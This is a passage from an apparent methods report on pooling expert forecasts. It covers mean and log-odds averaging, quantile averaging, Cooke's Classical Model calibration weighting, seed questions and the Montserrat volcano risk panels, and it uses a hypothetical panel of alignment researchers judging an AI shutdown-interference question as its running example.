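The case for the mean rests on a short piece of algebra. Let *pᵢ* be each person's answer, *m* the mean of the answers, and *x* the outcome, coded as 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. Each person's error has two parts:

*pᵢ* − *x* = (*pᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *x*).

Now square both sides and average over the panel. The cross term, 2(*m* − *x*)(*pᵢ* − *m*), averages to zero because people's distances above and below the mean cancel. What remains, after rearranging, is

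(*m* − *x*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *x*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)².

The squared error of the mean answer equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus the variance of the answers. These squared errors are Brier scores. If the shutdown statement turns out true, the six researchers' average score is 0.522, the variance of their answers is 0.115, and the mean answer's score is 0.522 − 0.115 = 0.407. If it turns out false, the variance is the same, the researchers' average score is 0.245, and the mean answer's score is 0.131.

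The mean therefore always scores better than the members do on average, unless everyone gives the same answer. It may still score worse than the best member. If the statement is true, the mean scores better than A, B and C but worse than D, E and F, and if it is false, the reverse holds. The mean can also be inaccurate. A score of 0.407 is much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. The guarantee of beating the average score is most useful to a funder who would otherwise have asked one researcher at random.

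The other rules don't have this guarantee, as their scores on the example panel show.

| Rule | Result | Brier score if true | Brier score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | – | 0.522 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 36% | 0.407 | 0.131 |
| Median | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| Average of log-odds | 26% | 0.553 | 0.066 |
| Log-odds extremised by 1.5 | 17% | 0.692 | 0.028 |

If the statement is true, the last three rules do worse than the average member. They do better than the mean if it is false, but only because they give lower probabilities in this case.

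### Why more people may add little

Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes. Alignment researchers may make the same errors because they read the same papers and often learned the same arguments from the same people.

Suppose each researcher's error averages zero over many questions and has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two researchers have correlation *r*. The error of the mean of *n* answers then has variance

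(*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With independent errors, *r* is 0 and the variance is just *σ*² / *n*. Correlated researchers therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.3, 40 researchers are equivalent to 40 / 12.7, or about three, independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to only 3.3, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. Six researchers whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to four independent ones, so a small, varied panel can provide more information than a large one drawn from a single school of thought. Shared errors may also help explain why averaging all 58 participants in the reef study was no more accurate than averaging a typical group of five to nine.

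The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure how strongly researchers' errors about advanced AI correlate until enough of the questions have been settled. The spread of the answers doesn't show the correlation, because a shared error shifts all the answers together without changing their spread.

### What each rule assumes about the evidence

The right way to combine two people's identical answers depends on whether they have the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts have each seen one flip land heads, so each gives tomorrow's flip a 2/3 probability of heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right answer is 3/4. The mean, the median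 and the log-odds average are all 2/3 in both cases. Multiplying the average log-odds by an extremising factor of about 1.6 gives 3/4.

The less people's information overlaps, the more extremising is appropriate, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). In the extreme case, everyone starts from 50% and each person's evidence is independent of the others' given the outcome. It is then correct to multiply their odds, which for *n* people means extremising the log-odds average by a factor of *n*. For the example panel of six researchers, this gives 0.17%, which few people would accept as a summary when two of the six said 70% and 90%.

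Extremising away from 50% also assumes that everyone started at 50%. Suppose two researchers both started at 10%, and each moved up to 20% after seeing independent evidence. The correct combined answer is 36%, higher than either researcher's own, because it uses both pieces of evidence. Multiplying their odds without allowing for the starting point gives 6%, as if the evidence counted against the claim. The shutdown statement has no obvious starting point.

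The mean instead suits cases where people have different pictures of how the world works and one of them is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the answer is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, whereas the log-odds average is 3.2%. The gap is much wider if one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing and another gives it one in a trillion. The log-odds average is then one in a million, but anyone who thinks the first engineer might be right should not cross the bridge.

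In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated these situations with two reports at a time and measured how much each rule lost compared with a forecaster who knew the correct probability. After ten bets, a bettor who lost 0.089 bits per question would have about 54% of that forecaster's wealth.

| Simulated situation | Mean | Average of log-odds | Multiplied odds |
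|---|---|---|---|
| One of two pictures is right, and each report describes one of them | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| The reports use independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The reports use independent evidence, but both state twice the log-odds it justifies | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Multiplying the odds of two reports is the same as extremising their log-odds average by a factor of 2. Extremising when it isn't needed is about as harmful as failing to do it when it is, so organisers should have a positive reason to extremise. The right adjustment is even harder to choose when reports share some of their evidence. When each simulated report used one shared observation and one private one, the best fixed factor was 1.2, but no fixed factor recovered the correct probability because the right adjustment changed from question to question.

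Extremising has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where organisers can use settled questions to choose a factor. Organisers of alignment panels have few such questions. Their respondents also share most of the published evidence and disagree largely about how to interpret it, so their situation is closer to the case of competing pictures. If an employee of an AI company does have private test results, persuading them to share the results with the panel is better than guessing a factor of 1.5.

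### What no rule can do

Any weighted average (linear pool) of perfectly calibrated forecasts, including an equal-weight one, is itself uncalibrated if it gives weight to at least two forecasters who sometimes differ. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved this in 2010 for yes-or-no events, and Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities.

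For example, suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each receives an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each then forecasts either 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, because 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, but their mean is still 80%. The mean is too cautious because it doesn't combine the evidence from the two separate clues. Averaging their log-odds also gives 80%, which is too cautious for the same reason.

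People are usually overconfident, which can offset this caution. Suppose both forecasters say 94% when their own clue justifies only 80%. When they agree, their mean of 94% is exactly right. When they disagree, saying 94% and 6%, their mean of 50% is right too. Gneiting and Ranjan give this as a reason linear pools succeed in practice. It also applies to alignment researchers if they are as overconfident as the experts whose 80% ranges contained the truth only about two-thirds of the time.

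*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes a correction called the beta-transformed linear pool. In its simplest form, it raises pooled probabilities that are above 50% and lowers those that are below. Setting the size of the adjustment requires forecasts with known outcomes, so the correction is of little use for a single panel answering questions that nobody can yet settle.

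There is also a conflict between two properties a sensible rule should have. One is that the result should be the same whether answers are combined before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the six researchers agree that a new test result is three times as likely if the shutdown statement is true as if it is false. Each should then triple their odds. If the organisers average the updated probabilities, the mean is 49%. If they instead update the old mean of 36%, they get 63%. Averaging the log-odds gives 51% in either order.

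The other property is that the result for one outcome shouldn't depend on how the organisers divide up the other outcomes. The mean has this property, but log-odds averaging doesn't. Suppose two researchers both give a 10% chance that a model fails the shutdown test. The first gives 80% to the model passing and 10% to no test being run, and the second gives 10% to passing and 80% to no test. With only two categories, "fails" and "anything else", both rules give 10%. With all three, the equivalent of log-odds averaging takes the geometric mean of the answers for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The chance of failure then rises to 15%, although both researchers said 10%. With three or more possible outcomes, a rule can have both properties only if it copies one respondent and ignores everyone else.

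### Averaging whole distributions

For a quantity, such as the percentage of runs in which a model interferes with its shutdown, each researcher gives a distribution rather than a single probability. Organisers can average the probabilities that researchers assign to the true figure being below each possible value. Or they can average quantiles, taking the mean of everyone's 5% quantiles, then of their medians, then of their 95% quantiles. Averaging quantiles is easier because it requires only the few numbers that respondents supplied.

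Averaging quantiles can also hide a disagreement completely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6. Both experts consider those values very unlikely, yet the combined range is as narrow as each of theirs, so a reader would think the panel was confident and agreed. Averaging their probabilities instead produces a distribution with one peak near 0.5, another near 10.5 and almost nothing in between.

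Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows why this happens. If two experts have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and the same variance *σ*², averaging their probabilities gives a variance of

*σ*² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / 4.

The second term grows as the experts' means move apart, and the variance of the quantile average has no such term. If each expert in the example has a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability average has a standard deviation of about 5. If the two distributions also have the same shape, the standard deviation of the quantile average is 0.3, and it would be the same if the means were a hundred units apart.

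Cooke then compared the two methods using 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. For each study, he tested whether the true values fell within the combined ranges about as often as they should. The quantile average failed at the 5% significance level in 28 studies, and the equally weighted probability average failed in two. At the 0.1% level, the counts were 15 and one. Cooke and colleagues also found that the median of the probability-averaged distribution was 29% closer to the truth overall than the average of the experts' medians.

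Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) defend quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They point out that it gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a lower variance, which can be an advantage when averaging probabilities makes the distribution too wide. They examined both methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. A related proposal, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, is to take the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value. The median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

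Those conditions are hard to meet. In Cooke's 49 studies, only 26% of the 530 experts passed the 5% test individually, and alignment researchers are not independent of each other. Quantile averaging suits interpolation, for example when experts have judged how far a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres and someone needs a distribution for 15. But to combine the views of people who disagree about the same quantity, the organisers should average probabilities.

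### Results on settled questions

In recent tests of yes-or-no forecasts, averaging helped, but the best rule differed between tests. Peng and colleagues used forecasts by 70 AI forecasters on questions that had since been settled. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than a thousand questions in common, and set aside the most accurate forecaster in each group. They then combined the others in 1,121 pairs.

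The mean was at least as accurate as both members of the pair in 65.7% of cases, and the log-odds average in 61.5%. The mean matched or beat the group's best forecaster in only 6.2% of cases, and the log-odds average in 4.6%. This comparison is demanding because Peng and colleagues identified the best forecaster with hindsight, but it shows that the best member is much harder to beat than the average one. Fitting unequal weights to earlier results raised the mean's figure from 6.2% to 28.1%, but organisers can do this only if they have earlier results.

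*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compared ways of combining ten forecasts per question. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean that dropped the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. The three methods performed almost equally well, and all did substantially better than a single forecast picked at random.

Taking medians of human forecasts improved accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gives some support for using the median. Losing one person rarely moves the median far in a large group, but it can move the median by 15 points on the example panel.

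These results may be of little use for a panel as divided as the invented one. When forecasts are close together, every rule gives nearly the same combined forecast, so a test in which most forecasts agree can't show which rule to trust when forecasts range from 2% to 90%.

For a small, divided panel, the mean is the easiest rule to defend. It always scores better than the average member, it suits a disagreement between competing pictures of AI, and it doesn't require guessing how much evidence people share. The organisers should still commit to a rule before they see any answers. Otherwise they could report anything from 17% to 36% from the same six people and plausibly defend the choice.

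## Weighting researchers by their calibration

Equal weighting ignores how well each researcher judges uncertainty. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, weights experts in the linear pool based on their answers to seed questions.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a seed question from a study of food-borne illness. The study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Nobody expected the experts to know the exact number, but a good expert could give a range that contained 200 without stretching from zero to several thousand.

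### Scoring calibration

For each seed question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the expected shares of true values in these intervals, from lowest to highest, are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The organisers count how many true values fell in each interval and turn the counts into observed shares, *s*. With *N* seed questions, the mismatch between the observed and expected shares is

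2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match exactly. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some mismatch by luck, and over many independent questions its size follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the expert's mismatch. A score near 1 means that luck would usually produce a larger mismatch, and a score near 0 means that luck would almost never produce one so large.

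Suppose that an expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true values. The mismatch is 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89, and a chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time. The table compares this expert with three others, all invented.

| True values in the four intervals | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
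| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 21.13 | 0.0001 |

The last expert's 90% ranges missed seven of the ten true values, so the very low score is fair. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a score of 1 requires exactly 5% of the true values to fall below the expert's ranges and 5% above, and 5% of ten is half a question. An expert needs at least 20 seeds to be able to score 1.

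Small differences in the calibration score mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions but different medians for four of them. One expert scored 0.83. The other scored only 0.39 despite giving the exact answer as the median on those four questions, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hemming and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, someone who gave the exact answer as the median on nine of ten questions could fail the usual 5% test. Exact answers are rare, but these examples show why organisers should use the score to identify very poor calibration and not to rank good experts.

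### Scoring information and setting the weights

The expert in the second row of the table gave ranges that contained every true value, perhaps because they were far too wide, and still scored 0.55. The Classical Model therefore adds an information score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability on fewer values.

The organisers first set an overall range for each question. It runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' quantiles and the true value, plus an extra 10% at each end. Let *r* be the share of this range that each of an expert's four intervals takes up. The information score for the question is

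Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

and the expert's overall score is the average across the seeds. Suppose the question asks for a percentage and the overall range is 0 to 100. Quantiles of 5, 50 and 95 spread the probability evenly, so they score 0. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite the wide range, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

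An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get no weight. The organisers then divide each product by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration in this product. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than 3, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. If the invented expert who scored 0.83 for calibration has an information score of 0.55, and the one who scored 0.0001 has three times as much, 1.65, their products are 0.46 and 0.00017. The second expert would get about 0.04% of the weight even without a cut-off.

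The cut-off also ensures that experts get their best expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe, as with the Brier score. The theory doesn't fix the cut-off's value, so organisers can use a standard threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that everyone gets some weight. They can also optimise it by trying each possible cut-off, scoring the resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of the two scores. Optimising usually leaves one or two experts with all the weight.

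Many studies also let the weights vary from question to question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less on it. Experts can thus signal which questions they know least about. The calibration part of the weight stays the same for every question.

Experts with no weight can still affect the result, because their answers help to set the overall ranges. In a study of ice sheets that Hanea and Nane describe, removing one such expert cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. They also describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best calibration score, 0.928, but the optimised pool of all three performed worse than each had alone. Removing one of the three restored the pool's score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlated answers caused the problem, but do not know exactly how.

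### What weights could do to the example panel

Suppose that only C and D, who gave the shutdown statement 10% and 40%, reach the cut-off, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The pooled answer is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%.

If only E and F pass, with the same weights, it is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%.

The equal-weight mean is 36% in both cases. A funder who saw 19% would probably make a different decision from one who saw 76%, even though the six researchers had given the same answers about shutdown and the difference came entirely from the seed questions. Weighting therefore depends mainly on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the question that matters.

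The example also breaks one of the method's rules. In nearly all applications of the Classical Model, experts give quantiles for an uncertain quantity, whereas for the shutdown statement they give the probability of a single event. Hanea and Nane warn against mixing the two kinds of question, because skill at one may not carry over to the other. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but few people have used it, and it needs many more seeds. To apply the standard method properly, the organisers would have to ask the panel for a quantity, such as the percentage of runs in which a model will interfere with its shutdown.

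### Tests on real panels

Cooke and his close colleagues produced much of the evidence in favour of weighting, and have made their data public so others can check it. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions.

Colson and Cooke first ran an in-sample test, which uses the same seeds to set the weights and to judge the result. The weighted pool had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than the equally weighted pool in 32 of the 33 studies. When each expert's weight was the same for every question, the weighted pool's score was typically 3.36 times that of the equally weighted pool. This test favours weighting, because the weighted pool was optimised on the seeds used to judge it.

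A fairer test scores the pools on seeds that weren't used to set the weights. For each study, Colson and Cooke set the weights using about 80% of the seeds, scored both pools on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. With ten seeds, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight. The weighted pool scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. It typically scored 1.44 times as high as the equal-weight pool, down from 3.36 times when no seeds were held back. In individual studies, its score ranged from less than half the equal-weight score to more than seven times as high.

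The weighted pools scored higher overall because they were more informative. On the held-back seeds, their information scores were about twice those of the equal-weight pools, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands between experts. That is reasonable, but a test on two or three held-back seeds can barely detect moderate overconfidence. Multiplying the two scores also fixes how much a narrower range can make up for worse calibration, and someone planning for a disaster may prefer a wide range that rarely misses.

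Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42. Calibration scores on the held-back seeds averaged 0.43 for weighted pools and 0.54 for equally weighted ones. A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5, so neither method did badly.

The individual experts did much worse. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, which usually means a calibration score of at least 0.05. In an older collection, Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05, but only 6.7% of 222 pools did, counting weighted and equally weighted pools together. These results are a strong reason to combine experts but a weaker reason to weight them by calibration, because equal weighting already removes most of the overconfidence.

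The medians support the same conclusion. Cooke and colleagues compared several kinds of forecast with 570 true values. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 65% larger than the weighted pool's median did, and 46% larger than the equally weighted pool's median did. The equally weighted pool's errors were about 13% larger than the weighted pool's (1.65/1.46 = 1.13), so most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and pooling whole distributions, which needs no seeds. In the ground beef question, the experts' medians averaged 533, whereas the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200. The 13% probably overstates the benefit of weighting, since the errors were measured on the same seeds used to set the weights.

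### Clemen's criticism and the replies

In 2008, Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, questioned whether weights would still help on questions that had not been used to set them. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used the reweighted pool to predict the answer to the removed question. Weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily happen by chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same method to more studies and found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

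Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights, and the pool gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by a factor of four, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the pool gives tails 32%. The test then scores the pool on the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, the pool's likelihood, meaning the probability it gave to what happened, is about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

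This reply is only partly convincing. The example starts from a record that is exactly half heads. Over all the records a fair coin could produce, the missing toss is independent of the others, so it fairly tests weights based on the rest. Weighting does badly because the two experts are equally poor and the weights follow chance differences between them. Cooke's complaint is stronger for the Classical Model's own score, which judges all the predictions together, so errors from this kind of test can build up. Colson and Cooke add that removing a single seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, but this sensitivity is also a reason to distrust the weights.

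Later tests held back more seeds at a time. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seeds each, split each panel's seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. Weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani then tried every possible split in 62 studies, and weighting did better in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke used a corrected version of that team's code for the 33 newer studies. They also report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from published ones for some of the same studies, which makes the earlier negative result harder to interpret.

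These tests support weighting on Clemen's general question, at least when the goal is a higher product of calibration and information. They do not show that the weights from any one study are reliable. In a study with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues held back every possible set of three seeds in turn. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and the weights for seven of them ranged from 0 to 100%.

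### Whether experts really differ

Weighting would be pointless if experts' scores differed only by luck, such as who happened to get familiar questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among the panel's members, so that each scrambled "expert" had answers from several real people. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the real panel's scores with the scrambled ones.

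If the differences between experts were luck, about two or three of the 49 panels would have an average calibration score in the top 5% of their scrambled versions, but 20 did. The very low scores were the hardest to reproduce by scrambling, which suggests that some experts are consistently poor at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

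This is good evidence that experts differ across a set of seed questions. But experts can differ in skill while ten seed questions measure the differences too poorly to improve on a simple average, which already cancels many individual errors. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good must believe that experts differ only by luck. The test also cannot show that the same people will do best on the questions of interest, because the organisers have answers only for the seeds.

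### Tests by other researchers and newer work

Hemming and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the reef study, which had not originally used weights. They used the 13 reef questions as seed questions for the 58 experts, who had worked in eight groups. Only 23 reached a calibration score of 0.05. For the typical group, the equal-weight pool scored 0.36 for calibration, as did most of the weighted pools. Optimised weights raised the information score from 1.14 to about 1.6, so the benefit was mainly narrower ranges, as in Colson and Cooke's studies.

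In some groups, the best estimates from the optimised pools were less accurate than those of the median individual, although the Classical Model does not aim to improve best estimates. The test also used the same questions to set and judge the weights, so it probably overstates the benefit. Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting can help but is not guaranteed to in any particular case. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile.

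A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that optimising may do more harm than good. It used panels of eight experts with 20 seeds and tested the pools on 40 new questions. On a measure where lower is better, weighted pools without optimisation scored 13% to 19% below equal weighting. Optimised pools put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing. Optimising clearly improved results in Colson and Cooke's in-sample test, but part of that improvement may have come from fitting the weights too closely to the seeds. Because the simulated experts had fixed abilities, the simulation could not test whether a real expert's skill carries over to new questions.

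*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts. It found that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some were unreliable. If the same holds for people, weighting will help most on panels that include some very poor judges of uncertainty, and may help less on small, carefully chosen panels.

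The choice of scoring rule is also open to question. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures, including the chi-square test, to 6,864 estimates from 49 Classical Model studies and found that they behaved differently. An expert who earns a large weight under one measure might earn a smaller one under another. The study reused existing data, so it does not add an independent set of experts.

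The combined evidence supports using weights cautiously. Organisers should also calculate the equal-weight pool and compare it with the weighted one on held-back seed questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that if weighting does better only on the seed questions used to set the weights, that might be a reason to choose equal weights for that study. If organisers use weights, a low fixed cut-off is safer than an optimised one, because the result then depends less on one or two people.

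### How many seeds to use

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when the organisers have at least a full day and no more than 35 questions of interest. They base this on experience, since nobody has properly studied how many questions experts can answer before they tire.

Ten seeds can reveal only large differences in calibration. The invented expert whose true values fell 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the four intervals gave ranges that missed four values out of ten when they should have missed one. That expert still scored 0.10 and would pass a cut-off of 0.05. With the same proportions over 20 seeds, the score would fall to 0.006. Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only 80% of the true values, with the misses split evenly between the two ends, would still score 0.62 after 20 seeds and would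 fall below 0.05 only after about 90.

Cooke accepts this limit and defends ten seeds as a compromise, because the differences between experts are usually large. A common rule for this kind of test requires at least five expected results in every interval, which would take 100 seeds. A looser rule of one per interval would take 20. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten seeds, which is another reason not to rely on the exact scores.

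Across Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the number of seed questions had almost no correlation with weighting's advantage on held-back questions. The best expert's calibration score had the strongest correlation with that advantage, at 0.50. Weighting seems to work best when the panel includes at least one very well calibrated person whom the seed questions can identify.

### What makes a good seed question

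A good seed question requires the same kind of judgment as the question of interest. The best seeds are questions from the same field whose answers will be known soon after the elicitation. Hanea and Nane give the example of a panel estimating the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. If the panel meets in November and a World Health Organization report on recent vaccination is due in December, the figures in that report make excellent seeds.

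If no such report is due, organisers can use unpublished results from the same field, predictions from a neighbouring field or, as a last resort, past results from a neighbouring field. In one case, nobody had data on how a parasite affects a particular oyster species, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the original species. The weights are harder to trust when the seeds are further from the real question, and Hemming and colleagues note that nobody knows how distant seeds can be before they stop predicting performance.

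Seed questions should also match the target questions in format. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities depend on each other. Seeds should also require reasoning under uncertainty, which they don't test if experts can remember the answer or look it up. Hemming and colleagues warn that looking up answers is a particular risk when experts answer remotely, and report that it happened in another of their studies.

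The seed questions should not all depend on the same event. The calibration score assumes they are independent, so if one unexpected event pushes six answers in the same direction, a well-calibrated expert could miss all six and lose nearly all their weight. When a panel covers several specialities, the organisers should include seed questions from each or run a separate panel for each.

The method can score a correct expert as wrong on questions whose answer is often zero. An expert who thinks zero is the most likely count may want to give zero as both the 5% and the 50% quantile, but the method requires the two values to differ. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues had to replace such answers with tiny positive numbers. When the true value was zero, it then fell below the expert's range and counted as a miss.

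At least two people who know the field should review the seed questions for fairness and clarity, and they cannot then serve on the panel. In a small field, this can be a real loss. Finding enough suitable questions may be even harder. Even for the Great Barrier Reef, which scientists monitor extensively, Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough questions that new data would answer within three to six months.

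## What volcanology and climate science show about weighting and combining

Volcanologists and climate scientists have had to advise governments before the evidence was conclusive. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists pooled their forecasts with calibration weights for almost two decades, and they could often check a forecast within a year. Glaciologists applied the same method to sea-level rise in 2100, which nobody can check yet. Other climate scientists interviewed experts one at a time and chose not to combine their answers.

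### Calibration weights on Montserrat

The idea of weighting volcanologists followed a failure of advice on another Caribbean island, Guadeloupe. An eruption on Martinique had killed as many as 29,000 people in 1902. When a volcano on Guadeloupe became restless in 1976, the authorities evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never came. Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that scientists quarrelled in public with each other, the press and politicians, and that volcanology lost credibility. In 1994 he and Gordon Woo proposed using the Classical Model in a future crisis.

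The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. About 12,000 people lived on the island at the time. Over the following years, pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash) helped destroy the main town, and one flow in June 1997 killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. By 2014 the population had fallen to just over 4,000.

The organisers wrote the seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks. One asked what percentage of deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and another asked the published cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers meant the questions to test reasoning about hazards more than scientific knowledge. Over the next decade, more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the island's observatory, and nearly all of them answered the same set.

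Under the usual scoring, the highest weight in this group was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall shows how an analyst can shrink that ratio by scoring the experts as if they had answered fewer seed questions. Counting each seed question as a third of a question cut the ratio to 27. The same adjustment would divide the mismatches of the invented experts in the previous section by three. The worst expert, whose ranges missed seven of ten true values, would have a calibration score of 0.07 instead of 0.0001 and would pass a cut-off of 0.05. The best expert's score would rise only from 0.83 to 0.96.

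Aspinall defends the adjustment because the people who commission a study find the weights easier to accept, and because the pool's wider ranges represent the group's uncertainty more cautiously. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that a ratio of 27 gives better eruption forecasts than one of 48,000. The weights on Montserrat therefore depended partly on what the participants and officials would accept.

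### What the forecasts were for, and how they did

A risk panel made the first full assessment in December 1997, and a committee appointed by the British government took over in 2003. It usually met every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that members typically judged 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large explosion or a collapse of the lava dome, and gave the probability of each over the next year. Any significant event at the volcano invalidated the old answers. The committee combined the pooled probabilities with models of the hazards and census figures to simulate how many people might die.

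The committee published its results in several forms. One was the chance that a person living in a given zone would be killed by the volcano in the next year, which it placed on a chart beside the risks of everyday hazards and occupations. The authorities liked this chart. Another was a curve showing the probability of at least a given number of deaths. The scientists could draw a second curve for a larger evacuated area to show officials how much moving the boundary would reduce the risk.

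It is hard to tell how much the figures influenced decisions. Nobody had set a tolerable level of volcanic risk, and officials did not formally explain to the committee why they moved zone boundaries. Aspinall and Wadge could link few, if any, decisions to particular advice, although most decisions were consistent with it. Several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials had not restricted access. The volcano killed nobody after June 1997 in the period Aspinall and Wadge describe, which ends in 2014.

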